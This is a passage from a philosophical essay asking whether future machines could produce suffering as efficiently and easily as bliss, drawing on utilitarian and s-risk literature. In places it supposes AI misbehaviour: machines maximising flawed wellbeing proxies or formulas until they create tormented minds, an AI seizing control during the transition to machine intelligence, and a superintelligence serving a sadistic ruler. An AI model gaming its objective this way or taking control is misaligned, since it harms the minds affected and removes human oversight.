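Choices look more promising, because they can define an exchange rate. If a well-informed mind would just barely accept a second of some pain in return for a second of some pleasure, we could call the two equal. But Tomasik points out that a programmer can make a computer print "This experience is worth being tortured for." That output is informative only if it reflects what is happening inside the computer, and we would need some other way to check that. The answer may also depend on when we ask. A person might accept the trade beforehand and beg to cancel it once the torture began, while someone at the height of an extreme pleasure might agree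 to any later suffering to prolong it. Tomasik doesn't think there is an impartial moment from which to judge.

Treating H and D as equal can mislead us even when we are equally unsure in both directions. Suppose D is equally likely to be ten times H, the same as H, or a tenth of H. If we set H at 1, the average value of D is 3.7, and a universe with equal amounts of hedonium and dolorium looks bad. If we set D at 1 instead, the average value of H is 3.7, and the same universe looks good. The answer depends on which unit we hold fixed, and Knutsson says nobody has justified that choice.

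### Totals, peaks and the cost of design

Knutsson stresses that H and D measure amounts, not intensity. Suppose one design gives a mind 100 units of pleasure for 50 joules, and another gives a mind 1 unit for a tenth of a joule. The first yields 2 units per joule and the second yields 10. A hedonistic utilitarian would fill the galaxy with the second design, although no mind in it would feel more than mild contentment. So H could equal D even if the worst possible pain were far more intense than the best possible pleasure. The evolutionary explanation is mostly about peak intensity, so it bears only indirectly on H and D.

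Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could make pleasures as rewarding as the worst torments are punishing, and suggest more tentatively that bliss or misery might go well beyond anything in human experience. They consider the objection that a feeling can't get stronger once it has captured all of a mind's attention. Such a limit would presumably apply to pleasure and pain alike, since both can fill a mind. They answer the objection by suggesting that a larger, "more conscious" mind might contain more of a maximally intense feeling. But a larger mind would presumably also use more energy, so this doesn't settle whether a few vast minds would be more efficient than many small ones.

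Knutsson also asks what "optimised" means. H and D could be the best yields that physics allows, or the best that anyone is likely to achieve. H and D might be equal at the limits of physics but differ greatly in every machine that a civilisation actually builds.

Finally, H and D don't include the resources and effort needed to invent the hardware and its software. Knutsson writes that even if H and D are equal, hardware optimised for pain may take fewer resources or be easier to create. The energy spent on design would hardly matter to a civilisation that could use the output of whole stars. A century-long project that used as much power as all of Earth's animals, microbes and other non-photosynthetic life would consume less energy than the Sun emits in a thousandth of a second. The difficulty of the design matters more, because if pleasure is harder to get right, fewer attempts will succeed,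 which lowers the expected amount of hedonium without changing H.

### Whether pleasure has a ceiling

Everything so far depends on the assumption that some experiences are better than neutral. Magnus Vinding questions this in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. He accepts that death usually reduced our ancestors' reproductive success more than any single achievement increased it. Even someone with many children had them through repeated effort, which death would have ended. But he doubts that pleasure is the opposite of pain in the way Shulman's "by symmetry" requires.

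Vinding describes a model in which cravings and needs drive us. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant, and a meal relieves it. The best possible state would then be one in which nothing bothers us. Some Epicureans held a similar view, calling the complete absence of pain the limit of pleasure. Knutsson (2022) defends a version of this view, called "undisturbedness", and argues that apparent counterexamples have less force than people have supposed.

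If they are right, H is zero. No arrangement of matter could produce an experience better than an undisturbed one, so hedonium would be worth no more than empty space, and any amount of dolorium would make the universe's total value negative.

The evidence here is introspective, and people's reports conflict. Vinding cites Roger Thisdell, a meditator who says he has felt intense bliss through deep meditation, drugs and fits of laughter, but who still concludes that pleasure doesn't exist as something positive. Yet someone sitting comfortably who hears a very good joke seems to go from fine to better than fine. A defender of the ceiling can say that this person must have been slightly restless without noticing it. That is possible, but if a disturbance can go unnoticed, it's hard to see what experience could count against the view. Vinding and Knutsson give a hedonist a reason to take seriously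 the possibility that H is zero, but not to consider it the most likely one.

Vinding is more persuasive about the limits of our experience. Shulman suspects that people would weigh suffering less heavily if they had felt pleasures as strong as hedonium's. Vinding answers that most of us haven't felt the worst suffering either, and that on the Epicurean view we are already much nearer to the best state than to the worst. Our limited experience is a reason to be unsure, but it doesn't in itself favour symmetry between suffering and bliss.

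He adds that intense pain may persist if future minds have to compete, since it seems to have been useful in the past. That forecast is about minds that do work, so it has no bearing on H and D, which describe matter used only to produce feelings.

### What human data can show

In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that our most intense pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as our mildest. In 2019 they collected 110 survey responses through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and discarded 13 that probably came from bots or people who weren't answering seriously. The other 97 respondents, aged 21 to 64, named their three most painful experiences, rated each from 0 to 10, and estimated how many times worse the most painful had been than the second most painful. They also answered equivalent questions about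 pleasure.

After excluding unclear or contradictory answers, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy had 77 estimates for pain and 77 for pleasure of how many times as intense a respondent's most intense experience was as the next. The median was 2 for both. The middle half ran from 1.5 to 5 for pain and from 1.5 to 3.5 for pleasure. If each step from one experience to the next doubles the intensity, seven steps are enough to cover a hundredfold range.

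They also simulated people who remember 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences each. The simulations matched the survey answers better when intensities followed a lognormal distribution, in which a few values are many times larger than the typical one, than when they followed a bell curve. More than 85% of respondents also described a larger gap than their own ratings implied. For example, someone might rate two pains 10 and 8, a ratio of 1.25, but describe the first as twice as bad as the second. This suggests that people compress a wide range of experience into the top of the scale.

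The study was a small pilot that relied on people's memory and their ability to put numbers on feelings. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call their support for the hypothesis tentative.

Each ratio compares pain with pain or pleasure with pleasure, so the matching medians are not evidence that H equals D. Someone whose two worst pains had intensities of 100 and 50, and whose two best pleasures had intensities of 10 and 5, would report a ratio of 2 for both, although their pains were ten times as strong. The survey also asked whether the greatest pain or the greatest pleasure had been more intense, but Gómez-Emilsson and Percy base no finding on the answers and defer investigating asymmetries until there is a larger sample.

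If the hypothesis is true, and some feelings are a hundred times stronger than others, then intense feelings must take far less energy per unit of intensity than mild ones in a human brain. The brain already uses such a large share of the body's energy that it can't use a hundred times more when a feeling becomes a hundred times stronger. Intense feelings may be more efficient only because a brain also spends energy on breathing, vision and other functions, regardless of what it feels. Hedonium and dolorium wouldn't have those functions, so the difference in efficiency might disappear.

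Even a perfect survey would describe only evolved minds. Human data are better evidence that the feelings evolution gave us can be changed. People with pain asymbolia recognise a stimulus as painful but don't suffer from it in the usual way, so detecting damage can be separated from the badness of pain. This fits Shulman's idea that engineers could adjust how good or bad things feel, but it doesn't show how far they could go in either direction.

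### How far to trust the default

Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 specialists whether the welfare of computer systems capable of subjective experience would be positive or negative overall. There was no consensus, though the answers leaned slightly positive. The reasons Caviola and Saad highlight concern how people will design, train and treat such minds, and have little to do with energy. Most participants also doubted that minds with more than a thousand times the human capacity for welfare would contribute much to the total within ten years. The survey did not cover hedonium or dolorium, which are further off than the systems it asked about.

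H = D is therefore a default assumption, which nobody can confirm until someone defines a unit of pleasure or pain for a machine. It's reasonable for a person who believes that some experiences are better than being undisturbed and that the machinery of pleasure is roughly the machinery of pain with the signs changed. That person should expect H and D to be similar in size, and should want a specific reason before accepting that one is a thousand times the other. Neither the disorder of injured bodies nor the severity of human pain is such a reason. A person who thinks that nothing is better than being undisturbed should reject the default, because on their view agony can be produced but bliss can't.

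## Whether wellbeing is harder to specify than suffering

Even if a joule can produce as much bliss as agony, a machine still needs a description of what to produce. Many people believe that a good world is much harder to describe than a terrible one. If they are right, an attempt to specify utopia can go wrong in many more ways than an attempt to specify hell.

### Complex goods and simple agony

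Most people want more from the future than pleasant feelings. They want real friends, true beliefs, the freedom to choose how they live, and enough variety that they aren't reliving the same perfect afternoon. Someone can be in agony without any of these things. If someone feels that they are burning alive, it doesn't help them that the fire is simulated, that nobody else is there, or that the same thing has happened a thousand times before.

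Chi (2024), in *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk*, argued that people who think value is complex but disvalue is not should give the worst futures more weight, relative to the best ones, than they usually do. In the comments, Lukas Gloor, Sotala's co-author on s-risks, gave the example of a world where everyone lives a varied and happy life inside a private simulation, among fake characters that exist only to react to the user. Gloor thought this would be better than a world of rats on heroin, but still not what many people would call utopia. A hell built the same way would be no less bad, and if anything, repetition, solitude and a lack of options would make it more horrifying.

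A user called calebp doubted that bad things are any simpler than good ones. Hostility and hate seemed to calebp about as complicated as their opposites, friendship and love. One could test this by writing one program that makes two robots behave recognisably as friends and another that makes them behave as enemies, then comparing the programs' lengths. Michael St Jules answered that some bads are complicated, but that extreme suffering is a simple one, and nearly everyone agrees it can be terrible. There is no such agreement about any equally simple good. For example, many people would discount someone's joy at being loved if the partner were a simulation with no feelings.

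This seems a good answer to calebp, since anyone who wants to make a terrible world can just cause pain, without hostility or hate. But it doesn't follow that a failed utopia will contain pain. Woodard, in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, separates the absence of a good from the presence of a bad. His example is Ash, who loves chocolate but one day can't taste it. Ash's day is worse than it would have been, but the missing pleasure is not itself a bad thing in his life. Similarly, the fake friends in Gloor's simulations could make the lives less good without making anyone suffer. Mathison (2018) argues in a doctoral thesis that a theory of what makes us badly off doesn't follow trivially from a theory of what makes us well off. So even a complete list of what makes a utopia wouldn't settle what makes a hell. The complexity of value explains why a careless designer would fail to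 create a utopia, but gives much less reason to think that the designer would create a hell instead.

Chi raises a related problem for people who think that satisfying preferences is what matters. They may have to approve of creating lots of people who crave green cubes and then supplying the cubes, which seems bizarre. Yet creating such people and withholding the cubes seems bad. One way out is antifrustrationism, the view that a future person's frustrated preferences make the world worse, while satisfied ones don't make it better. On that view, adding a new mind can never improve the world, so there is no good target to specify.

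### Whether simple also means cheap

Chi also argues that the simplicity of suffering could make the worst futures much worse than the best ones are good. People commonly define complexity by how much computation something takes, so complex goods probably use more energy than suffering does.

One objection is that "easier to achieve" doesn't mean "larger at the maximum". Something can be complex because it takes a long description or because it takes a lot of computation to run, and often only one of these is true. A few lines of code can run forever, while a very long program may finish in a second. Likewise, a good world might take centuries of philosophy to describe but hardly more computation to run than a simple one. Suppose that a million simulated people share an environment, and that computing the environment takes as much energy as computing a thousand of them. The environment then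 adds only 0.1% to the energy needed. The friends people meet there require no extra energy, because each friend is already one of the million people whose lives count.

Gloor's point that dystopias "can be packed tightly" is harder to answer. Friendships and plans need a whole mind, whereas pain might need only part of one. If a hundred stripped-down minds could run on the energy one full person needs, and each suffered as badly as a full person can, a galaxy could hold a hundred times as many terrible lives as good ones. But it is doubtful that such a mind would suffer so badly. If Shulman is right, strong pain needs memory and reflection as much as strong pleasure does, and grief and humiliation clearly involve both. Chi's argument is not meant for people who think the worst suffering is complex too.

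Another commenter, River, pointed out that we can infer little about the expected future from the best and worst possible ones. The worst suffering could outweigh the best happiness even though we should expect more happiness than suffering. Chi agreed, and said the argument was only about the range of possible futures.

A pure hedonist doesn't face this asymmetry. If pleasure is the only good, fake friends and endless repetition don't make it less good, and a machine can pack happy minds as tightly as miserable ones. Only the comparison between H and D remains.

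### How one flaw can spoil a future

The philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill offer a toy model of how fragile a good future might be. It appears in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). They suppose that the value of a future is the product of N factors, which could be things like happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and no factor depends on another:

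V = X₁ × X₂ × … × X_N

Each factor averages 1/2. Because the factors are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

E[V] = (1/2)^N = 2^(−N)

With five factors this is 1/32, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores above 0.48. A future can score well on almost every factor and still have a low overall score. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with six factors, which score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021 because of the single 0.03.

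These results depend on multiplying the factors. If value were their average instead, the expected value would be 0.5 however many factors there were. Multiplying makes sense if each good has value only alongside the others, so that a free and diverse world without happiness is worthless, but it makes less sense if each good is worth something by itself. For example, a world of very happy people who are all alike seems much better than nothing.

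Since no factor can fall below 0, neither can the product. Moorhouse and MacAskill put extinction at 0, so their model can't represent a future worse than extinction. It describes how a future can lose its value, but not how suffering arises. Allowing factors to range from −1 to 1 wouldn't let it represent terrible futures properly, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. A world of miserable slaves that scored −0.8 for both happiness and freedom would get 0.64, the same as a world that scored 0.8 for both.

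It makes more sense to subtract suffering. Suppose that a future contains suffering with probability p, and that the amount, if there is any, is a random number between 0 and 1. The expected loss is then p/2. If goodness needs five things and badness only one, the expected good is 1/32, so a 1/16 chance of suffering, or about 6%, is enough to make the average future worthless. These numbers are invented to illustrate the argument from complexity, which works only if suffering is on the same scale as the best possible good and which needs a separate estimate of p.

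Moorhouse and MacAskill do subtract bads later in their essay, when they discuss views that put an upper limit on the value humanity can add to the universe. Some of these views count goods and bads separately and limit only the goods. Suppose the limit is 1, a happy society around a single star already scores 0.5, and the same quantity of suffering scores −0.5. A civilisation that filled 10²² stars with happiness, except for one star's worth of suffering, could then score at most 0.5. On such a view, a tiny proportion of suffering can stop a future from being great.

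The random draws also leave out people's efforts to bring about better outcomes. The companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), warns against concluding that great futures must be very unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. A narrow target is a much bigger problem if people disagree about what to aim for.

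### What hedonists disagree about

Hedonists have only pleasure to specify, but they disagree about what it is. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that two people who both become classical utilitarians may still differ over what pleasure is, which sizes and types of brain or other physical structure produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. Even if both think consciousness is a matter of computation, they have to choose from a vast range of possible experiences, many of which nobody has ever had. If there are no objective moral facts to guide them, Forethought sees no reason to expect them to choose the same one.

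Such disagreements hardly matter today, because people with very different views agree that it is good to be healthy, but they could matter enormously once a machine optimises for one definition of wellbeing as far as it can. In his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians splitting into camps with slightly different conceptions of optimal pleasure, "hedonium-1, hedonium-2, etc". He asks whether each camp would find the others' paradises as worthless as paperclips.

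Carlsmith follows an idea of Yudkowsky's to its conclusion. Yudkowsky claimed that if you began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what a machine using it created would fall rapidly. The usual argument for this is that two measures can agree in familiar cases but diverge in extreme ones. If a machine searches every possible arrangement of matter for the highest score on a slightly wrong measure, the arrangement it finds may score no better on the right measure than one chosen at random.

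Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples of small changes are of rather specific kinds. One of them is leaving out consciousness, which is not a small change to a definition of happiness. Some disagreements among hedonists may matter little. For example, someone who thinks the joy of music is slightly better than the joy of friendship should still be delighted by a galaxy full of the latter.

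A 1,000-byte specification of the worst pain should be as easy to spoil as one of the best pleasure, and two sadists could disagree about whether to produce dolorium-1 or dolorium-2. Such disagreement makes bliss harder for a hedonist to specify, but no harder than agony.

Disagreement about what pleasure is can have more drastic effects. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses language agents, programs that combine a language model with written records of their memories, goals and plans. Researchers put a group of these agents in a simulated village called Smallville, where one agent, given the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Agents like this probably have no pleasure if pleasure is a kind of feeling, but they might have some if it is a kind of attitude. A machine that worked from an attitudinal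 theory could therefore fill a galaxy with such agents in order to produce pleasure, and a hedonist who thinks that pleasure is a feeling might conclude that it had produced none.

### Where zero lies

The hedonic zero is the point on the valence scale that separates good experiences from bad ones. Woodard quotes Sidgwick, who called it the "hedonistic zero" and identified it with a perfectly neutral feeling. People can often say roughly where it lies for them, but in a simple artificial agent there may be no fact about where it lies.

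The learning program in Tomasik's dialogue receives rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose it acts 100 times and receives 0.6 on average. For the same actions and rewards, the total value of its life is +60 if a reward of 0 is neutral, +10 if 0.5 is neutral, and −40 if 1 is neutral.

Watching the program doesn't help either. If its designer adds a constant d to every reward, the total over 100 actions rises by 100d whatever the program does, so the best strategy remains the best by the same margin. Subtracting 1 from every reward would likewise make all the rewards zero or negative without changing which strategy is best. Daswani and Leike (2015) make the general point in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that replacing every reward r with cr + d, where c is positive, doesn't change the learning problem in any relevant way. The rewards therefore don't determine a zero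 point or a unit.

The constant does make a difference if the agent can affect how long it lives. An agent that receives only positive rewards gains by carrying on, and one that receives only negative rewards gains by stopping. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, considers a proposal of this sort for where to put the zero. He finds it unconvincing because he would still feel the difference between pain and pleasure if he knew exactly when he was going to die, and because a simple program has no concept of death.

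Tomasik finds it more plausible that pain is what an agent avoids and pleasure is what it seeks. If recovering from an injury were rewarding, an animal would injure itself to recover again, so injury has to be something it wants to avoid. But it is often unclear which an agent is doing. A person at dinner is both seeking food and avoiding hunger. A program that balances a pole could be seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one.

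Brains may physically separate reward from punishment. Tomasik describes a theory on which dopamine signals reward and serotonin signals punishment. Nerve cells can't fire at a negative rate, so punishment needs a second signal. A program that uses a single number for both has no such division. If this division is what gives people a hedonic zero, designers could build minds that have one by copying the two separate systems, but they couldn't assume that every mind has one.

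Daswani and Leike propose a measure with a zero of its own. They define an agent's happiness at each step as how much better things have turned out than it expected:

happiness = r + γV(new) − V(old)

Here r is the reward, V is the agent's estimate of its total future reward before and after the step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the sign of this quantity once the agent has adjusted its expectations.

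But it follows that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, however good or bad that world is. An agent that receives −1 at every step for ever, with γ at 0.9, correctly expects a total of −10, so its happiness at each step is −1 + 0.9 × (−10) − (−10) = 0. A mind in permanent torment would count as neutral once it had learned to expect nothing else. Daswani and Leike distinguish happiness from pleasure, which they identify with reward, and they set consciousness aside, so this isn't a failure by their own standards, but it would be a serious one in a machine that used their formula to decide which minds to create. Such a machine could score well by creating minds that always expect disaster, never learn otherwise, and so feel relief at every moment when it doesn't happen.

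### What each mistake would produce

Suppose that a designer builds a machine to fill the galaxy with bliss but has the wrong theory of consciousness. If computation isn't enough for feeling, the machine will produce nothing that feels, and the same mistake would ruin the plans of someone who wanted to produce agony. (A designer who wrongly thought that some conscious minds felt nothing could let the machine mistreat them, but they would suffer as a by-product of other work.)

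A wrong zero can be worse. Imagine a scale of feeling from 0 to 1 on which the true zero is 0.5. The machine can build blissful minds, which feel 0.9 and take 10 joules each, or drab minds, which feel 0.4 and take 1 joule each. It builds whatever gives the most value per joule according to the designer's zero:

| Designer's zero | Blissful minds, value per joule | Drab minds, value per joule | What the machine builds |
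|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | +0.04 | −0.1 | Blissful minds |
| 0.2 (too low) | +0.07 | +0.2 | Drab minds |
| 0.95 (too high) | −0.005 | −0.55 | Nothing |

If the zero point on the machine's wellbeing scale is too low, the machine fills the galaxy with minds whose lives are slightly worse than not existing, and counts those lives as good. If the zero point is far too high, it builds no minds at all. Neither error produces extra wellbeing, so of the mistakes considered here, this one has the clearest bias towards suffering.

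The suffering would be mild, however. The machine has no reason to create a mind that scores below the designer's zero, so no mind in the example would feel worse than 0.2. The total amount of suffering could still be astronomical, but only a huge error could produce anything like dolorium. The problem arises mainly because the machine adds up the value of many minds that each take few resources to create. As Moorhouse and MacAskill note, someone who cares about total wellbeing might prefer a vast population with comparatively low welfare to a smaller and happier one. A designer who told the machine to create only experiences far above any plausible zero would lose some efficiency and avoid most of the danger.

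The designer might also choose the wrong proxy, the thing the machine measures in place of pleasure itself. If the proxy is a smile or a printed statement of happiness, the easiest way to maximise it probably doesn't involve a mind, so the result would again contain neither pleasure nor suffering. Proxies that only a real mind can satisfy are riskier. Tomasik lists screaming, crying and swearing among the verbal responses to both pain and pleasure, so a machine that maximised them could produce either. So could a machine that maximised how strongly an experience holds a mind's attention.

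Internal measurements of AI systems are open to similar mistakes. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which training a language model on an emotionally neutral maze engaged a "welfare axis", a direction in the model's internal activity that existed before the training. Pushing the model along this axis changed its sentiment, its confidence, and how often it backtracked or refused harmless requests. Maximising the model's position on the axis might therefore make it very confident without giving it any joy. *The Pain Axis* (2026) warns that researchers who find such directions by contrasting two sets of examples may pick up properties that merely accompany the one they want.

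Intensity has no bias towards pleasure or pain, but another proxy, the wish to continue, may favour suffering. People usually want more of what gives them pleasure, but addicts often don't choose to stop either. Tomasik gives the example of people who inject drugs with needles that may carry HIV, and whose choices are a poor guide to how much pleasure they can expect overall. A machine that looked for minds that never choose to stop might therefore score a wretched mind that would do anything for its next dose as highly as a blissful one.

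Someone who wanted to produce agony could make the same mistakes. But if a simulated brain can feel, they could simply copy a human one and hurt it, without a theory of pain or any idea where the neutral point between good and bad experience lies. Someone who wanted to produce bliss could similarly copy a person at the happiest moment of their life and replay that moment for ever. But the worst moments in human lives seem to be much more intense than the best, so the copied agony would be much stronger than the copied joy. To produce joy as intense as that agony, they would have to invent pleasures that nobody has ever felt, which would require knowing what pleasure is.

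## Who would aim at wellbeing and who would aim at suffering

The best reply to the symmetry claim is that somebody would have to want to cause the suffering, and few people would, even though copying a brain and hurting it may take less knowledge than inventing new pleasures. If people choose the goals of the most powerful machines, and far more of them want bliss than agony, then a machine that seeks good experiences is much more likely than one that seeks bad ones.

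### Why intentions favour the good

MacAskill's main argument for optimism in chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is that people sometimes do good things simply because they are good, but rarely do bad things simply because they are bad. *On the prospects of longtermism* (Persson and Savulescu, 2024) quotes his argument that even the perpetrators of history's worst crimes usually had some other end in view, and that even sadists may have been trying partly to keep power or display their status. He concludes that eutopia is much more likely than its opposite.

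In an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, MacAskill said we could imagine how humanity might reach the best possible future. People would get through the dangerous period, think for a long time about what mattered, and then set out to build that future. He found it much harder to imagine everyone getting together and deciding to build the worst possible world. Even so, he thinks we might waste almost all of the future's potential, and he calls arguments of this sort weak evidence.

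Selfish motives also mostly lead beings to aim at wellbeing. MacAskill points out that beings who can make plans generally use that ability to improve their own lives, and he expects them to make up most of the future population. A hen on a factory farm can't do this, and neither could a digital mind built to serve others, so the argument is weaker if the future contains many such minds.

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman suggested that if H equals D, "quite weak benevolence" could be enough to make the future good. If a civilisation spends a thousandth of its energy on hedonium because its members are mildly kind, and a ten-thousandth on dolorium because a few of them are cruel, the future is still good by Shulman's calculation, with net wellbeing at 0.09% of the maximum possible. Hardly anyone has a selfish reason to turn into dolorium, but Shulman added that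 people who only want pleasure for themselves could produce hedonium by turning into it or making copies that do.

Persson and Savulescu accept that motives are asymmetric. They argue that pleasure seems to attract us by its own nature, and that nothing can by its own nature attract us on some occasions and repel us on others. If a person recoils from a pleasure, something else must explain it, such as guilt. But they deny that this makes a good future more likely, because harming is much easier than helping. Anyone with a car could injure dozens of people today by driving into a crowd, while hardly anyone could heal that many. They also claim that technology has produced weapons of mass destruction but nothing that does a comparable amount of good, though vaccines seem to be a counterexample.

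Their argument is mainly about harm that people do by mistake or while pursuing something else. They concede that if extremely good and extremely bad futures could come about only on purpose, the good ones would be much more likely. The harm they describe as easy is mostly destruction. Someone who wanted to fill a galaxy with agony would have to build an enormous number of working minds and keep them running, which is much harder than driving into a crowd.

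### Whether altruists will gain influence

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) argues that altruism will probably become more influential with time. He reasons that someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reasons to survive, gather resources and fend off rivals as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves, and that the altruist can expand first and be generous later. His argument responds to a common fear that altruism will lose influence because competition rewards selfishness.

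Evolution hasn't worked like this so far, and Christiano gives two reasons. Animals don't work backwards from distant goals, so they had to evolve a direct appetite for food, safety and offspring. Parents also can't reliably pass on their values, since each child develops its own. Machine intelligence could remove both limits. Competition would then favour patience. Patient investors end up with more of the wealth, and people who care about the next century's government will use their political influence to shape it rather than to win this year's contests.

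Christiano thinks that people's long-term wishes today are mostly altruistic, because most selfish wishes concern the near future. He guesses that a future shaped by everyone's long-term wishes might be ten times worse, by his own standards, than one shaped by his wishes alone, but probably not a thousand times worse. He also suspects that altruists would create most of the value even if they held only 1% of the resources, because selfish people have little reason to create large populations or to make sure that new minds enjoy their lives.

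Christiano's argument is weakest where it infers kindness from patience. *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a Center on Long-Term Risk critique of Christiano, adds fanatics to a simple model of competing groups. Altruists who plan for the long term start as 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, while fanatics start as 0.2% and spread at 1.8. Everyone else cares mainly about the near future and spreads at a rate of 1. The altruists' share climbs to just over 20% and then shrinks, while the fanatics' share keeps growing. According to the critique, no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage permanently, but altruists aren't likely to either.

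This undermines Christiano's confidence in the altruists more than it supports a forecast of mass suffering, because a fanatic's ideal universe might contain many temples and no torture. A more serious difficulty, which Christiano conceded when a commenter raised it, is that human values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence. He had not addressed that period, and an AI that gained control during it could determine the outcome before patience gave the altruists an advantage.

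### Whether abundance makes people generous

Forethought considers another reason to expect altruism, which is that people may become extremely rich. Most of us get less and less from each extra dollar we spend on ourselves, but the hundredth life we save does as much good as the first.

A small model shows why this could matter so much. Suppose that spending c dollars on yourself is worth a × ln(c) to you, and that spending g dollars on others is worth b × g. An extra dollar for yourself is then worth a/c, and an extra dollar for others is worth b. You do best by spending on yourself until these are equal, which happens at

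c = a/b

and giving away everything beyond that. If a/b is $10 million, someone with $5 million gives nothing, while someone with $10 trillion gives away 99.9999%. A faint concern for others is enough, provided that the person is rich enough and that the two curves really have these shapes.

Billionaires don't behave much like this. Forethought puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of that income. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that even vastly greater wealth won't do much to raise the share that people spend on others. The evidence is weak partly because some billionaires may be saving money to give away later.

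Forethought accepts that a very rich civilisation would probably devote most of its resources to the wishes that take the most resources to satisfy. But those wishes might be selfish. Some people might want galaxies as collectors' items, ever more shrines to themselves, or larger works of art than a rival has. Others might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as they want 1,000. This last wish isn't altruistic, but a hedonistic utilitarian would welcome the result, and it is the sort of thing Shulman meant by personal hedonism.

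The model also applies to cruelty. If we replace "spending on others" with "spending on punishing my enemies", and the wish for punishment never levels off, a rich enough person will spend nearly everything on punishment. Abundance would produce more of whatever people want without limit, so we still need to know what that is.

### Machines and altered minds

MacAskill's generalisation is about people, and in the same interview he says AI systems might care about things that are alien to us and perhaps have no moral value. The asymmetry applies to a machine if people choose its goal and succeed in giving it that goal. If the machine acquires a goal by accident, we can infer very little about that goal from the rarity of human sadists.

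Persson and Savulescu's explanation might extend the asymmetry to some machines. If pleasure is attractive by nature, it should attract any being that feels it. But a machine that felt pleasure would be drawn to its own, not necessarily to anyone else's, and a machine that felt nothing would not be drawn to pleasure at all.

Forethought asks whether different kinds of beings would come to share moral views if they reflected under good conditions. It doubts the common view that humans would largely agree with one another while AIs and aliens would not agree with us, because the preferences that humans share are too vague to lead everyone to the same detailed picture of the best future. Such agreement would have to come from something about the world itself. For example, having a good experience might incline anyone who has it to believe that it is good, and this could be true of a sentient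 AI as well as a human.

If nothing of the kind exists, humans may never agree on which future is best. This would weaken MacAskill's account of everyone building that future together. It would weaken the asymmetry less, because people who disagree about the best future can still all be horrified by one full of suffering.

Human motives might not last either. An agnostic about the distant future can point out that people will probably learn to redesign their own minds. Suppose they make themselves less anxious and, as a side effect, slightly more impulsive. These more impulsive people then choose the next changes. A government might make its citizens more obedient and find that they have also become more hostile to outsiders, which makes those outsiders easier to mistreat. After thousands of rounds of changes, the resulting minds might have little in common with ours. Our dislike of cruelty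 depends on the brains that evolution gave us, and all of recorded history comes from people with roughly those brains.

The agnostic is right that we can't simply extrapolate human history a million years ahead, but that doesn't make every outcome equally likely. People with roughly our motives would make the first changes, and few of them would choose to become cruel. Those who care about the future would also try to keep their descendants from drifting too far, which Christiano expects machine intelligence to make easier. Most drift would presumably lead to strange interests rather than a love of agony. The objection should therefore make us less sure that future minds will seek wellbeing, but it gives us much less reason to think they will seek suffering.

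### Cruel rulers

Some people want others to suffer. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) uses "malevolent" for people with very high levels of at least some of the four traits psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Mild forms of these traits are common. Many people flatter their bosses or enjoy seeing a politician they dislike trip over, but few enjoy watching torture.

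A few people who aim at suffering have ruled countries. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Mao took pleasure in watching torture. After the 1944 plot against him, Hitler ordered his subordinates to hang the plotters with piano wire and film their deaths. According to his minister Albert Speer, Hitler loved the film and had it shown again and again.

MacAskill may be right that such men also wanted power and status, and even that sadists want suffering because they enjoy it, not because it is bad. But these motives matter less to the symmetry claim, which is about machines that produce suffering. A ruler who enjoys other people's agony could order a machine to produce it without thinking of it as bad.

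People who would aim at suffering may also be more common among those who control powerful AI than in the general population. Althaus and Baumann suggest that malevolent people may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, because they often crave power and their traits may help them get it. Suppose that ten people in every thousand would use absolute power to fill a galaxy with bliss, and that one in a thousand would fill it with agony. If we chose a ruler at random, bliss would be ten times as likely as agony. But if the cruel person is twenty times as likely as any of the others to seize absolute power, agony becomes twice as likely as bliss. These numbers are invented to illustrate how easily selection could reverse an asymmetry that holds in the general population.

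Past tyrants lost power or died. Althaus and Baumann worry that a tyrant with an obedient superintelligence and a digital copy of his own mind might never do either, and that nobody would be left to restrain him. They acknowledge that specific scenarios are speculative and that the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader dangers, such as war and extremism, is fairly weak.

A sadist also might not want suffering on a cosmic scale. Someone who likes to watch suffering can watch only so many victims, and the dictators of the last century spent far more on armies and monuments than on private cruelty. A sadistic emperor of the galaxy might keep a few million victims and use the remaining resources to build monuments to himself. This would be horrible, but the suffering would take far less energy to produce than a galaxy filled with dolorium.

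### People who think that suffering is deserved

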